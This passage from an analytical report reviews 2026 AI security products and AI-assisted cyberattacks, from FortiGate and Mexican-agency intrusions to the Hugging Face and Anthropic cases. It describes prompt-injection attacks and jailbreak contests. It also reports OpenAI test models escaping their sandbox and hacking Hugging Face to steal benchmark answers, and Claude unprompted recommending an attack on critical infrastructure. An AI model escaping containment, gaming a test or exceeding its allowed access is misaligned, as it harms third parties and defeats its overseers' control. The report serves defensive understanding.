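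### Forty-five million vulnerabilities

CrowdStrike's Project QuiltWorks is mainly a consulting service that includes some software. Experts review how a customer manages vulnerabilities, AI models scan the customer's applications and code, and CrowdStrike ranks the vulnerabilities by how likely an attacker is to reach and exploit them. Partners such as Accenture and EY then help fix them and report to the customer's board. Customers buy the service as a renewable 12-month subscription, according to CrowdStrike (2026).

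On 5 May, CrowdStrike (2026) announced eight more partners and the first results. One of EY's clients, a Fortune 100 company, had identified nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours. CrowdStrike presented this as a demonstration of AI's power to find flaws.

The scan most likely reached 45 million by counting the same flaws again on every machine. The number can't refer to different published flaws, because the CVE catalogue gained only about 235,000 entries between 2018 and the spring of 2026. A company with 100,000 machines and 450 open flaws on each would reach 45 million without AI discovering anything new. CrowdStrike did not explain how it counted.

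CrowdStrike did not say how many of the 45 million flaws an attacker could use or how many the client fixed in the following month, which would be more useful to know than the total. It did concede that "not everything can be patched", so ranking the flaws is the most valuable part of the service, but it is also the part CrowdStrike has supported with the least evidence. There also appears to be no independent test of QuiltWorks.

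One of the new partners was Kevin Mandia's company Armadin, whose agents continuously attack a customer's network, with permission, to find which weaknesses an attacker could exploit. This addresses a real problem with long lists of flaws, because a successful attack is better evidence of risk than a severity score. Like Kramer, Mandia was selling a remedy for the danger he had predicted in March.

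The products overlap with the briefing's advice, but they leave much of the work to the customer.

| What the briefing recommends | Closest product | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Point agents at its own code | QuiltWorks scans | Fix the flaws without breaking the software |
| Patch continuously | Cato's virtual patches, which buy time | Install the real fixes |
| Segment the network and filter outbound traffic | Network services such as Cato's | Decide which machines need to connect to what |
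| Authorise containment in advance | Cato's Agentic Threat Prevention | Decide what software may shut off |
| Set up a permanent vulnerability team | QuiltWorks' consultants | Keep enough expertise to judge the consultants' work |

Agentic Threat Prevention, which Cato launched on 3 August, is designed to predict how an attacker would move through a particular customer's network and then change the network's protections to block that path. This is much more ambitious than writing a filter for a published flaw, but harder to evaluate, because if the predicted attack never comes, the prevention may have worked or there may never have been an attacker. Cato's announcement includes a supportive comment from an analyst at the market research company IDC, but no test results.

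### A prize for fooling an agent

Cato was also selling protection for its customers' own AI agents. It had launched Cato AI Security on 17 March, two weeks before Kramer's post about Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August, Kramer wrote in Fortune that controlling what agents do was becoming "the number one security challenge enterprises face". On 17 November, Cato launched AgentSense, which provides some of that control.

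AgentSense mainly defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise some invoices, one of which contains an instruction to email the company's customer list to a stranger. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ* (2026), AgentSense continuously compares the agent's actions with what the user originally wanted, and examines how untrusted material is influencing the agent. It should block the email in this example because summarising invoices doesn't require sending one.

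Cato believes this approach can stop unfamiliar attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising particular wording. Attacks are difficult to catch when the malicious action resembles the task. If the employee had asked the agent to pay the invoices, a hidden instruction to change one account number would be much harder to distinguish from the job.

To accompany the launch, Cato offered $10,000 to each of the first three people who could make a protected agent stray from its task. TechRadar's headline, *This security company is offering $10,000 to anyone* (Cawley, 2026), left out the limit of three. According to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), Cato planned to use any weaknesses that contestants found to improve AgentSense, which existing licence holders could already use.

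Inviting strangers to attack a product is better than asking customers to trust it, but Cato ran this contest on its own product. Three winners would show only that some attacks work. If nobody won, the meaning of that result would depend on how many skilled people had tried. To interpret either outcome, a buyer would need to know how many attempts were made, how often the same attacks succeeded against an agent without AgentSense, and how often AgentSense blocks legitimate work. The last figure matters because a tool that blocked every action would also block every attack.

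Cato's prize was small by the standards of the year. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $300,000 in October for attacks on models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In August, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a $100,000 challenge with Amazon Web Services, a game in which players manipulated a fictional attacker's agents. It taught people about prompt injection but, unlike Cato's contest, did not test the company's own product.

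### Agents against agents

The industry's slogan was that companies should fight agents with agents, and it appears in the title of SecurityWeek's *The Mythos Moment*. The column argues that companies need network visibility, a single platform and autonomous control, the same three pillars as in Kramer's March post. It then recommends one agent for same-day protection against published flaws and another for unknown attacks, which are the two halves of Cato's product.

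The column never names Cato's products, but the biography at the end identifies its author, Etay Maor, as Cato's vice president of threat intelligence. Maor cites a 1,500% rise in discussion of the malicious use of AI as evidence that attackers had begun using agents. The rise is weak evidence of attacks, because discussion can increase for other reasons, such as heavy news coverage.

The slogan is right about some jobs. When flaws are reported faster than people can read about them, agents can sort them, draft filters and search code, and people or ordinary software can check the results. But the slogan is misleading if taken to mean that only an agent can stop an agent. Mozilla had locked some shared objects in Firefox, and they stopped Mythos Preview every time, with no agent involved.

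### One platform or the basics

On 17 June, Kramer (2026) restated the case for a single platform in *Frontier AI Models Point to a Shift Defenders Are Not Ready For*. Companies have to secure their own use of AI and defend against attackers who use it, while vendors sell new AI defences, which Kramer admits have brought "a significant amount of noise". Kramer argues that the network is the natural place to connect an intruder's scattered traces, because users, applications and infrastructure meet there.

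The article ran in Infosecurity Magazine as an opinion piece, with Kramer's job listed under the title. It links to two pages on Cato's website, though it doesn't recommend Cato by name, and it praises "some platforms" that generate protections as soon as somebody publishes a flaw. Cato had published its pilot of such a system sixteen days earlier.

Kramer's argument had improved a little since March, as it now included a continuing role for people in strategy and in understanding attackers' intentions. Kramer still offered no comparison between companies with one platform and companies with several products. A single platform also has its own risk. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A service that can protect every customer within minutes can spread a faulty update just as quickly, so a buyer should ask how the service tests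 new rules and how quickly it can withdraw one.

Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC took the opposite view to Kramer's, telling Axios that "the fundamentals are what you should be focusing on". These fundamentals were controlling who can use which data, managing accounts properly and keeping up with vulnerabilities. Adamski argued that AI would mostly make existing problems worse, so many companies could defend themselves adequately by addressing them. Axios added that high costs and changing restrictions put the best models out of reach for most small and medium-sized companies anyway.

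These speakers had commercial interests too. PwC sells security advice, Venables's firm invests in security, and Stanislav Fort was selling the AISLE system that he told Axios could search code for a fraction of the cost of the leading models. But it is harder to make money by telling a company to remove old accounts than by selling it a new platform, which makes Adamski's advice somewhat more credible.

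Some evidence supports Adamski. Axios, citing Verizon, reported that attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of the incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Even a perfect virtual patch for every flaw would not have stopped the first step in most of the other incidents, where better account management might have helped. But neither Adamski nor Axios said what share of AI-assisted attacks basic measures stop, so it would be a guess to say they stop most of them.

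Cato's advice is closer to Adamski's than its advertising suggests. On its product page, Cato advises customers to start by patching critical flaws and reducing what they expose to the internet, then to limit each user's access and divide up the network. The main disagreement is over how much a company should spend on AI defences before it has done these things. I think most companies should do the basics first, because they also work against human attackers and several of them don't become weaker as attackers get faster.

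But the basics take money and work. Companies are slow at patching, with a median of 43 days to fix known exploited flaws, according to Verizon, and Adamski conceded that many medium-sized companies lack the money and staff to keep up. For a company with two security employees, a filter that somebody else maintains may be the most realistic way to protect a system it can't patch this month. That is the reason to buy one, rather than a belief in zero time.

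A company should also ask who is giving the advice. Many companies buy security through resellers. In a promotion running from 1 May to 24 December 2026, Cato Networks offered resellers' salespeople $5,000 for each of the first ten qualifying trials of Cato AI Security at very large new customers. Such payments are legal and common in the industry, but a security chief would want to know about this one if a reseller recommended a trial.

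### Which products will last

A security chief also risks buying a product that soon becomes part of another one. In the interview *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of KuppingerCole, which sells research and advice, compared AI security with the early market for fraud detection. Fraud vendors first sold separate tools for recognising devices, applying rules and analysing behaviour. The market matured when buyers wanted to combine the results from these tools and judge each payment as it happened.

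Care expects something similar for AI agents. He thinks the surviving products will be those that control, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. He expects tools that scan models, list the components of AI systems or check their settings to mostly become features of larger platforms. He thinks separate products for detecting prompt injection are "on borrowed time", because network gateways and the AI companies' own safeguards will absorb them. He cites several acquisitions in 2026, including Cisco's purchase of Astrix.

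AgentSense fits this forecast fairly well because Cato already sells it as part of a platform and it checks an agent's actions instead of only searching for suspicious text. The forecast is worse for start-ups that sell only prompt-injection detection. A company that needs such protection now could still buy it, but a one-year contract would be safer than a five-year one.

Care's analysis supports Kramer's prediction that platforms will win the market, but it doesn't show that platforms stop more attacks. Large vendors can win because buyers prefer one contract and one bill, or because the vendors can afford to buy smaller competitors.

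## Attacks that used AI in 2026

How much a company should spend on AI defences depends partly on how attackers use AI. Kramer's phrase on CNN, "agentic attackers", fits attacks in which AI agents do most of the work of finding a way in and using it, even if a person chose the victim and gave every order.

### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Sela had mentioned this campaign to CNN, and *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the details. AWS investigators found the attacker's plans, victim data and source code on a server the attacker had left open to the public.

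The attacker used software to scan the internet for firewall login pages that the owners should not have exposed, then try common passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication. This required no flaw in the firewalls, and criminals could do it long before language models, so the figure of 600 is weak evidence of what AI added. There were also fewer victims than firewalls, because some organisations owned several.

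AI mattered more after that. The firewalls' configuration files contained passwords and descriptions of the victims' internal networks. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts that sorted this material, plan the next steps and supply commands. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. This goes well beyond the web page in Sela's chat logs. AWS thought that so much custom software would normally point to a well-funded team.

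The person still ran the attack, and often failed. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. When an exploit failed, the attacker couldn't fix it, and when a network had up-to-date software and few open entry points, the attacker moved on to an easier target. But in several organisations, the attacker broke into the system that manages everyone's accounts and took complete databases of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which can be a step towards ransomware, though AWS does not report any ransomware being used.

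AI probably didn't act as an agent in this attack, because a script guessed the passwords and a person carried out the AI's plans. Arete, an incident-response company, concluded that AI improves efficiency but doesn't replace technical skill. That seems slightly too strong, since somebody with modest skills took over several organisations' networks. The case supports Adamski's advice about fundamentals, because taking the login pages off the internet or requiring a second login check would have blocked this way in.

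### Nine agencies in Mexico

An overlapping campaign relied much more heavily on agents. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit Security, Sela's company, investigated the case and published its full report on 10 April, after giving the victims time to respond.

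The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. The intrusions reached tax records, the civil registry, patient files and electoral systems. Gambit counted hundreds of millions of stolen citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the data must include many of them more than once.

Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the Mexican government's computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. AI also produced thousands of reports on which machine the hacker should attack next and which passwords to use. It isn't clear which model wrote them. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* credits ChatGPT, but the same quotation in Security Affairs seems to refer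 to Claude. The hacker used at least 20 security flaws. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

Check Point, the company Kramer co-founded, called AI the "operational core" of the attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead stressed the human role in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which describes a capable operator who directed every stage. Both descriptions can be right, because AI may have done the work while a person made the decisions.

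The attack therefore counts as agentic, though less clearly than the 75% figure suggests. That figure gives a command that lists the files in a folder the same weight as one that copies a tax database. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, because it had announced its existence and $61 million in funding about a week before the story broke.

ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* reports that the attacker also got into the network of a water utility in Monterrey. The attacker had no experience with industrial control systems, but Claude, without being asked, recognised one on the network, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. The attempt failed, so the episode shows that AI can identify such a target for an inexperienced attacker, but not that it can get the attacker into the controls.

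### A zero-day in textbook style

On 11 May, Google said it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit, which it believed they had developed using AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that several prominent criminals were planning a mass attack together. Their script bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source program for managing computers, but an attacker would still have needed a valid username and password.

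Google told the software's maker, which released a fix. Google thought its discovery might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered the attack too. Neither account mentions victims.

Google had high confidence that an AI model, though probably not its own Gemini, had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this on the script's many explanatory comments, textbook style and invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are better at spotting than conventional tools. This makes it plausible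 that a model found the flaw but doesn't establish it.

Google's account gives no evidence that an agent was used, so this case doesn't count as an agentic attack. A less famous case in the same report comes closer. A group with suspected links to China used two publicly available agent tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool recorded what it learned about the target and used that record to choose its next step, while the other looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. Google says these tools need little human oversight, but it doesn't say whether the group breached either target.

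Google also saw a North Korean group use thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Xiao and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that AI could speed up this kind of work.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

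The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay off the open internet, but they got out of the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, then used stolen credentials and zero-days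 to take solutions from its database.

OpenAI's staff had chosen the task and weakened the safeguards, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, calls the incident "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". It is the year's clearest example of an agentic attacker. The models also made the decisions that people had made in Mexico and in the 2025 espionage campaign, which the term does not require.

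The incident is also relevant to Peña's doubt that models can identify which information is worth stealing. These models picked a company likely to have what they needed and found it there. But a model taking a test can easily recognise the solutions, so the incident is weak evidence about harder choices of what to steal.

The incident is limited evidence of what criminals could do. OpenAI had switched off the monitoring that would normally block such activity, and the models used what the company called a substantial amount of computing just to get online. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident shows what agents could do to a real company in July 2026, but to repeat it, a criminal would have needed comparable models, enough money and a way to run the models without safeguards.

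It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but also that Hugging Face had already started containing the attack when the two companies made contact. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), cites a Politico report that the agents were loose on the internet for more than four days and attacked a second AI company. The members asked OpenAI to release its logs and explain what each model did.

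OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the models also used four accounts on four other online services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the attack. A language model sorted security alerts and helped pick out the ones that mattered. But when the company asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive records in-house.

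Security companies quickly drew lessons from the incident. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) compares it to a warning shot. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* tells executives to stop treating tests of AI models as low-risk. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, was calmer, writing that the agents had taken a familiar path and that its existing rules covered such behaviour.

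Elastic is probably right about the individual steps, but matching rules to an attack is easier after the victim has published a timeline. An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. Hugging Face's list of repairs included making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

### Agents as insiders

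In *The Hugging Face incident exposes the wrong AI security debate* (Fortune, 7 August), Kramer (2026) treats the incident as a warning about companies' own agents. Kramer compares an agent to an insider who misuses their access to a company's systems, and argues that companies should control how agents interact with users, data, applications and other agents.

Kramer does not expect AI companies to provide this protection. He argues that the team that builds a product is rarely the best one to secure it, which he says was also true of ordinary business software 20 years ago. He dismisses the debate over whether American or Chinese models are more dangerous, since a company needs the same controls either way. He wants AI companies, security companies and governments to work together, and praises an alliance led by Nvidia as a start.

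The comparison with insiders describes OpenAI's side of the incident well, since the models were already on its network and went far beyond their assigned task. For Hugging Face, however, the agents were outside attackers of the kind Kramer had warned about in March. A company that controlled only its own agents would still be exposed to agents run by others.

The incident fits less well with Kramer's low expectations of AI companies. OpenAI ran the test, weakened the models' refusals and built the environment that failed to contain the models. Better controls at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, whatever Hugging Face had bought. Kramer could fairly reply that OpenAI should have had a specialist design those controls, though Cato sells such expertise.

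### Choosing what to steal

In August, Gambit reported on three unrelated attackers who had used AI during intrusions, one of them connected with the ransomware group The Gentlemen. The report gives more direct evidence on Peña's point, because the attackers asked AI to help identify valuable files.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an intrusion in which Claude copied two databases at the operator's request, transferred one copy to the operator's machine, and deleted that copy from the victim's server. The people in these cases still gave instructions, but they had handed AI part of a judgement that Peña considered human. Using AI to choose files doesn't show that it chose well, and it may have passed over the victims' most valuable ones.

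Claude also made mistakes. At an Australian utility, it ran into errors when it tried to change a firewall's settings. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), which summarises Gambit's report, mentions accidental network outages caused by automated changes of this kind. An outage can alert the victim to a thief who wants to go unnoticed. An agent that causes one can therefore be as much of a liability to an attacker as an agent that invents successes, which Anthropic had seen in the 2025 campaign.

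Most of these agents are hard to classify as agentic attackers. Copying a database on request is only one step of an attack, and it comes after someone has found a way in.

### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In late October, a start-up called Cathedral announced that its agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company as linked to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk had led. The agents used vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

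According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some data in its sales, personnel and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and messages between employees. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the access the same day.

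Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about whether Cathedral's work was legitimate research. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

If Cathedral's account is right, this was an agentic attacker, though one run by researchers who reported their findings. The "under 12 hours" is the time taken to find a way in, but it is unclear whether one agent or a thousand worked at once, or whether Cathedral's staff spent weeks preparing. Cathedral also had an interest in reporting a short, memorable number.

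The result is still important because of the target. In April, AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended network. Anthropic presumably knew as much as anyone about AI agents as attackers, and its monitoring noticed something, yet agents still reached its pay records. Anthropic couldn't have prevented this just by checking its own code, because the vulnerabilities were in its suppliers' software.

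### The victim's AI at Binance

The most expensive attack of the year came in late October, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, the attackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

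The AI tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the victim's use of AI, and that the rest of the attack needed no AI.

On that reading, people attacked Binance, not an AI agent. They spent months deceiving other people, and they used the access that Binance had already granted to the AI tool. Kramer's comparison with insiders fits this case better than it fits Hugging Face, because the thieves took control of something the company trusted. The case is also a warning to security chiefs who had followed the spring's advice to deploy agents quickly, because an agent with wide access can make a successful deception much more costly.

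Sham interviews were an established North Korean method. CSIS had described North Korean operatives using AI to invent job applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and work several remote jobs at once. CSIS estimated that they took about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, less than a third of the Binance loss.

### Eighty-nine per cent more

A handful of cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. In the best-known attempt to count them, CrowdStrike reported 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. CSIS replied that AI had made these attacks faster and cheaper, but that most still relied on existing methods.

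CrowdStrike's 89% increase is in attacks by groups it classed as AI-enabled, which may not have used AI in every attack. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. If four of them use AI in the first year and eight in the second, the number of attacks by AI-enabled groups doubles from 400 to 800, even though the total stays at 1,000. In most of those attacks, AI may have done no more than correct the spelling in an email. The count can also rise because investigators have got better at recognising which groups use AI. Interpreting the 89% requires knowing what CrowdStrike counted as AI-enabled and how many attacks there were to begin with.

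CSIS disputes the count's importance but not its accuracy. Its evidence is fairly good. LAMEHUG, Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands, was no more effective than ordinary malware, by CrowdStrike's own assessment. Criminals who bought AI-written malware often got code full of errors they couldn't recognise. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions used no malware at all, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords.

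But an old method can do more harm when AI improves it. CSIS itself cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on a phishing email written by AI. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but previously lacked the staff to attack on a large scale. The attacker in Mexico seems to fit that description.

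CSIS also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", apparently before the Hugging Face incident. That incident made the description out of date as a judgement of what agents can do, but the description may still have been right about what criminals were doing. The 89% figure is even older, because it covers a period that ended before any of the spring's models were public.

Most later figures don't show how many attacks involved AI. For example, an August report from CrowdStrike found that attackers had targeted 88% of known flaws within two days, according to The Deep View's summary. The figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers went on to use, so it measures how quickly they acted. It can't cover all published flaws, because VulnCheck found known exploitation of only 1.4% of new ones.

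ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their makers advertised as no longer refusing harmful requests. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. New models of this kind appeared about three times as often in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. ThreatDown, which sells security software, calls them malicious, but people also download such models out of curiosity or to write fiction that other models refuse to write. With so many available, an attacker can easily get an unrestricted model, though many of these are small and much weaker than the ones in the Hugging Face incident.

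Sophos (2026), another security company, reached a conclusion about deception similar to that of CSIS. It found that AI had helped criminals use tricks that already worked on a larger scale and in better language. Its researchers also saw criminals advertising voice bots and AI-generated personas for romance fraud.

### What a victim can see

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks that used AI, partly because victims usually can't tell. A company's records show that somebody logged in, ran a program and copied a file, but they look much the same whether a person typed the commands, a conventional script ran them or a model chose them. The FortiGate attacker used open-source tools that professional testers also use, and AWS warned that finding those tools on a network proves little.

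Speed can be a clue that an attacker used AI, since a person can't carry out thousands of different actions in a night. But a conventional script can also work that fast, and an agent can work more slowly. The main clue in Google's case was code written in a model's style, but this clue will become less useful as more attackers and ordinary programmers write with AI. CSIS adds that AI can remove the clues investigators use to identify a particular group, such as its grammatical mistakes, programming habits and working hours.

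Hugging Face had unusually good evidence but still couldn't identify the model. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack actually came from an AI company's own test that had escaped, a possibility Hugging Face didn't mention.

Investigators confirmed most of the year's cases with evidence from the attacker's side. AWS found the FortiGate attacker's files on an open server, and Gambit recovered material from servers that the attacker in Mexico controlled. OpenAI and Cathedral identified themselves. An AI company can also notice misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it can't see what someone does with a model running on their own computer. ThreatDown points out that no provider can log or block the use of such a model.

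A victim may not notice an attack. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The incidents happened between April and July because test environments were misconfigured, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The models had used weak passwords and exposed systems, so the organisations may have been poorly monitored, but criminals also look for such targets.

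The confirmed cases are a small and biased sample, because investigators are most likely to catch attackers who leave their files publicly accessible or use an American company's model. AWS's description of an attacker who depended on AI and gave up easily may be accurate for that person, but a more skilled attacker would have been less likely to leave enough evidence for such a description.

None of this proves that investigators are missing AI's role in many attacks. Ten confirmed cases would mean 20 attacks if investigators recognise AI in half of the attacks that use it, or 500 if they recognise it in one in 50. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Total damage is easier to observe, because a company can tell that its files are locked even if it can't tell who or what locked them.

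## August to December 2026: the spring forecasts checked

In the spring, Kramer, Anthropic and many of the security companies predicted that other AI companies would soon match Mythos Preview, that Chinese open-weight models would follow within months, that defenders would struggle with a flood of patches, and that attacks would surge. By December, the forecasts about models were fairly easy to check because testers can run the models. The forecast about attacks was much harder to check because victims rarely know whether an attacker used AI.

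### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI had caught up with an early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, although Anthropic had expected a rival to need at least six months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. It had come to that conclusion only the night before.

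OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had been similarly cautious in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but this time it became more definite within weeks. By 1 September it was describing Astra as the first model it planned to release that met the Critical threshold, according to Fortune (2026), and it limited the release. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which contained 20 high-severity flaws, Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in a chain of exploits.

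In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt a risky action. These measures address much of what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face, although Astra played no part in it.

OpenAI also made Astra harder to trick. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI also watches accounts and refuses more requests from those it considers risky.

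Irregular, which had tested OpenAI's models in 2025, also found a large improvement. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, sets objectives on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for the new model on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. The difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

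### A network with no planted way in

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find on its earlier ranges, but not on Zero Energy.

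On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Small samples are less of a problem here than in the spring, because twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 76%.

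Headlines reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, but that was its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares passing a test with writing one, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would take.

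The cost matters more than the record time. Completing an attack on AISI's much weaker spring network with Mythos Preview would have cost very roughly $8,000. The $168 computing cost would deter hardly anyone who could get the model to carry out the attack.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

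Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the model never refused. The network had automated security controls, but no staff watched it or responded to alarms. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network, so the test shows much less about how well they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version.

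Other differences from a real company could help or hinder an attacker. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A real company has more ways in, including employees an attacker can deceive, but also more machines to search. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker could use to look things up and download tools. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models could do. That is reasonable for their skill at attacking a network, but not for their ability to stay hidden, which the test didn't measure.

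AISI considers the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating. They concern the part of the rating's definition about new attacks on well-protected targets, and meeting that part alone is enough for the rating. GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges suggests that it was still limited in the other part, building zero-day exploits. It is also debatable whether a network without a security team counts as well protected, and Matin's December 2025 claim that defenders would easily catch such attacks remained untested.

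Kramer had also expected the next Google Gemini to follow Mythos Preview. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic's models were therefore not the only ones to reach real systems, but reusing exposed credentials is much easier than Zero Energy. AISI had not yet published results for Google's models on the new range.

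### How far behind the open models were

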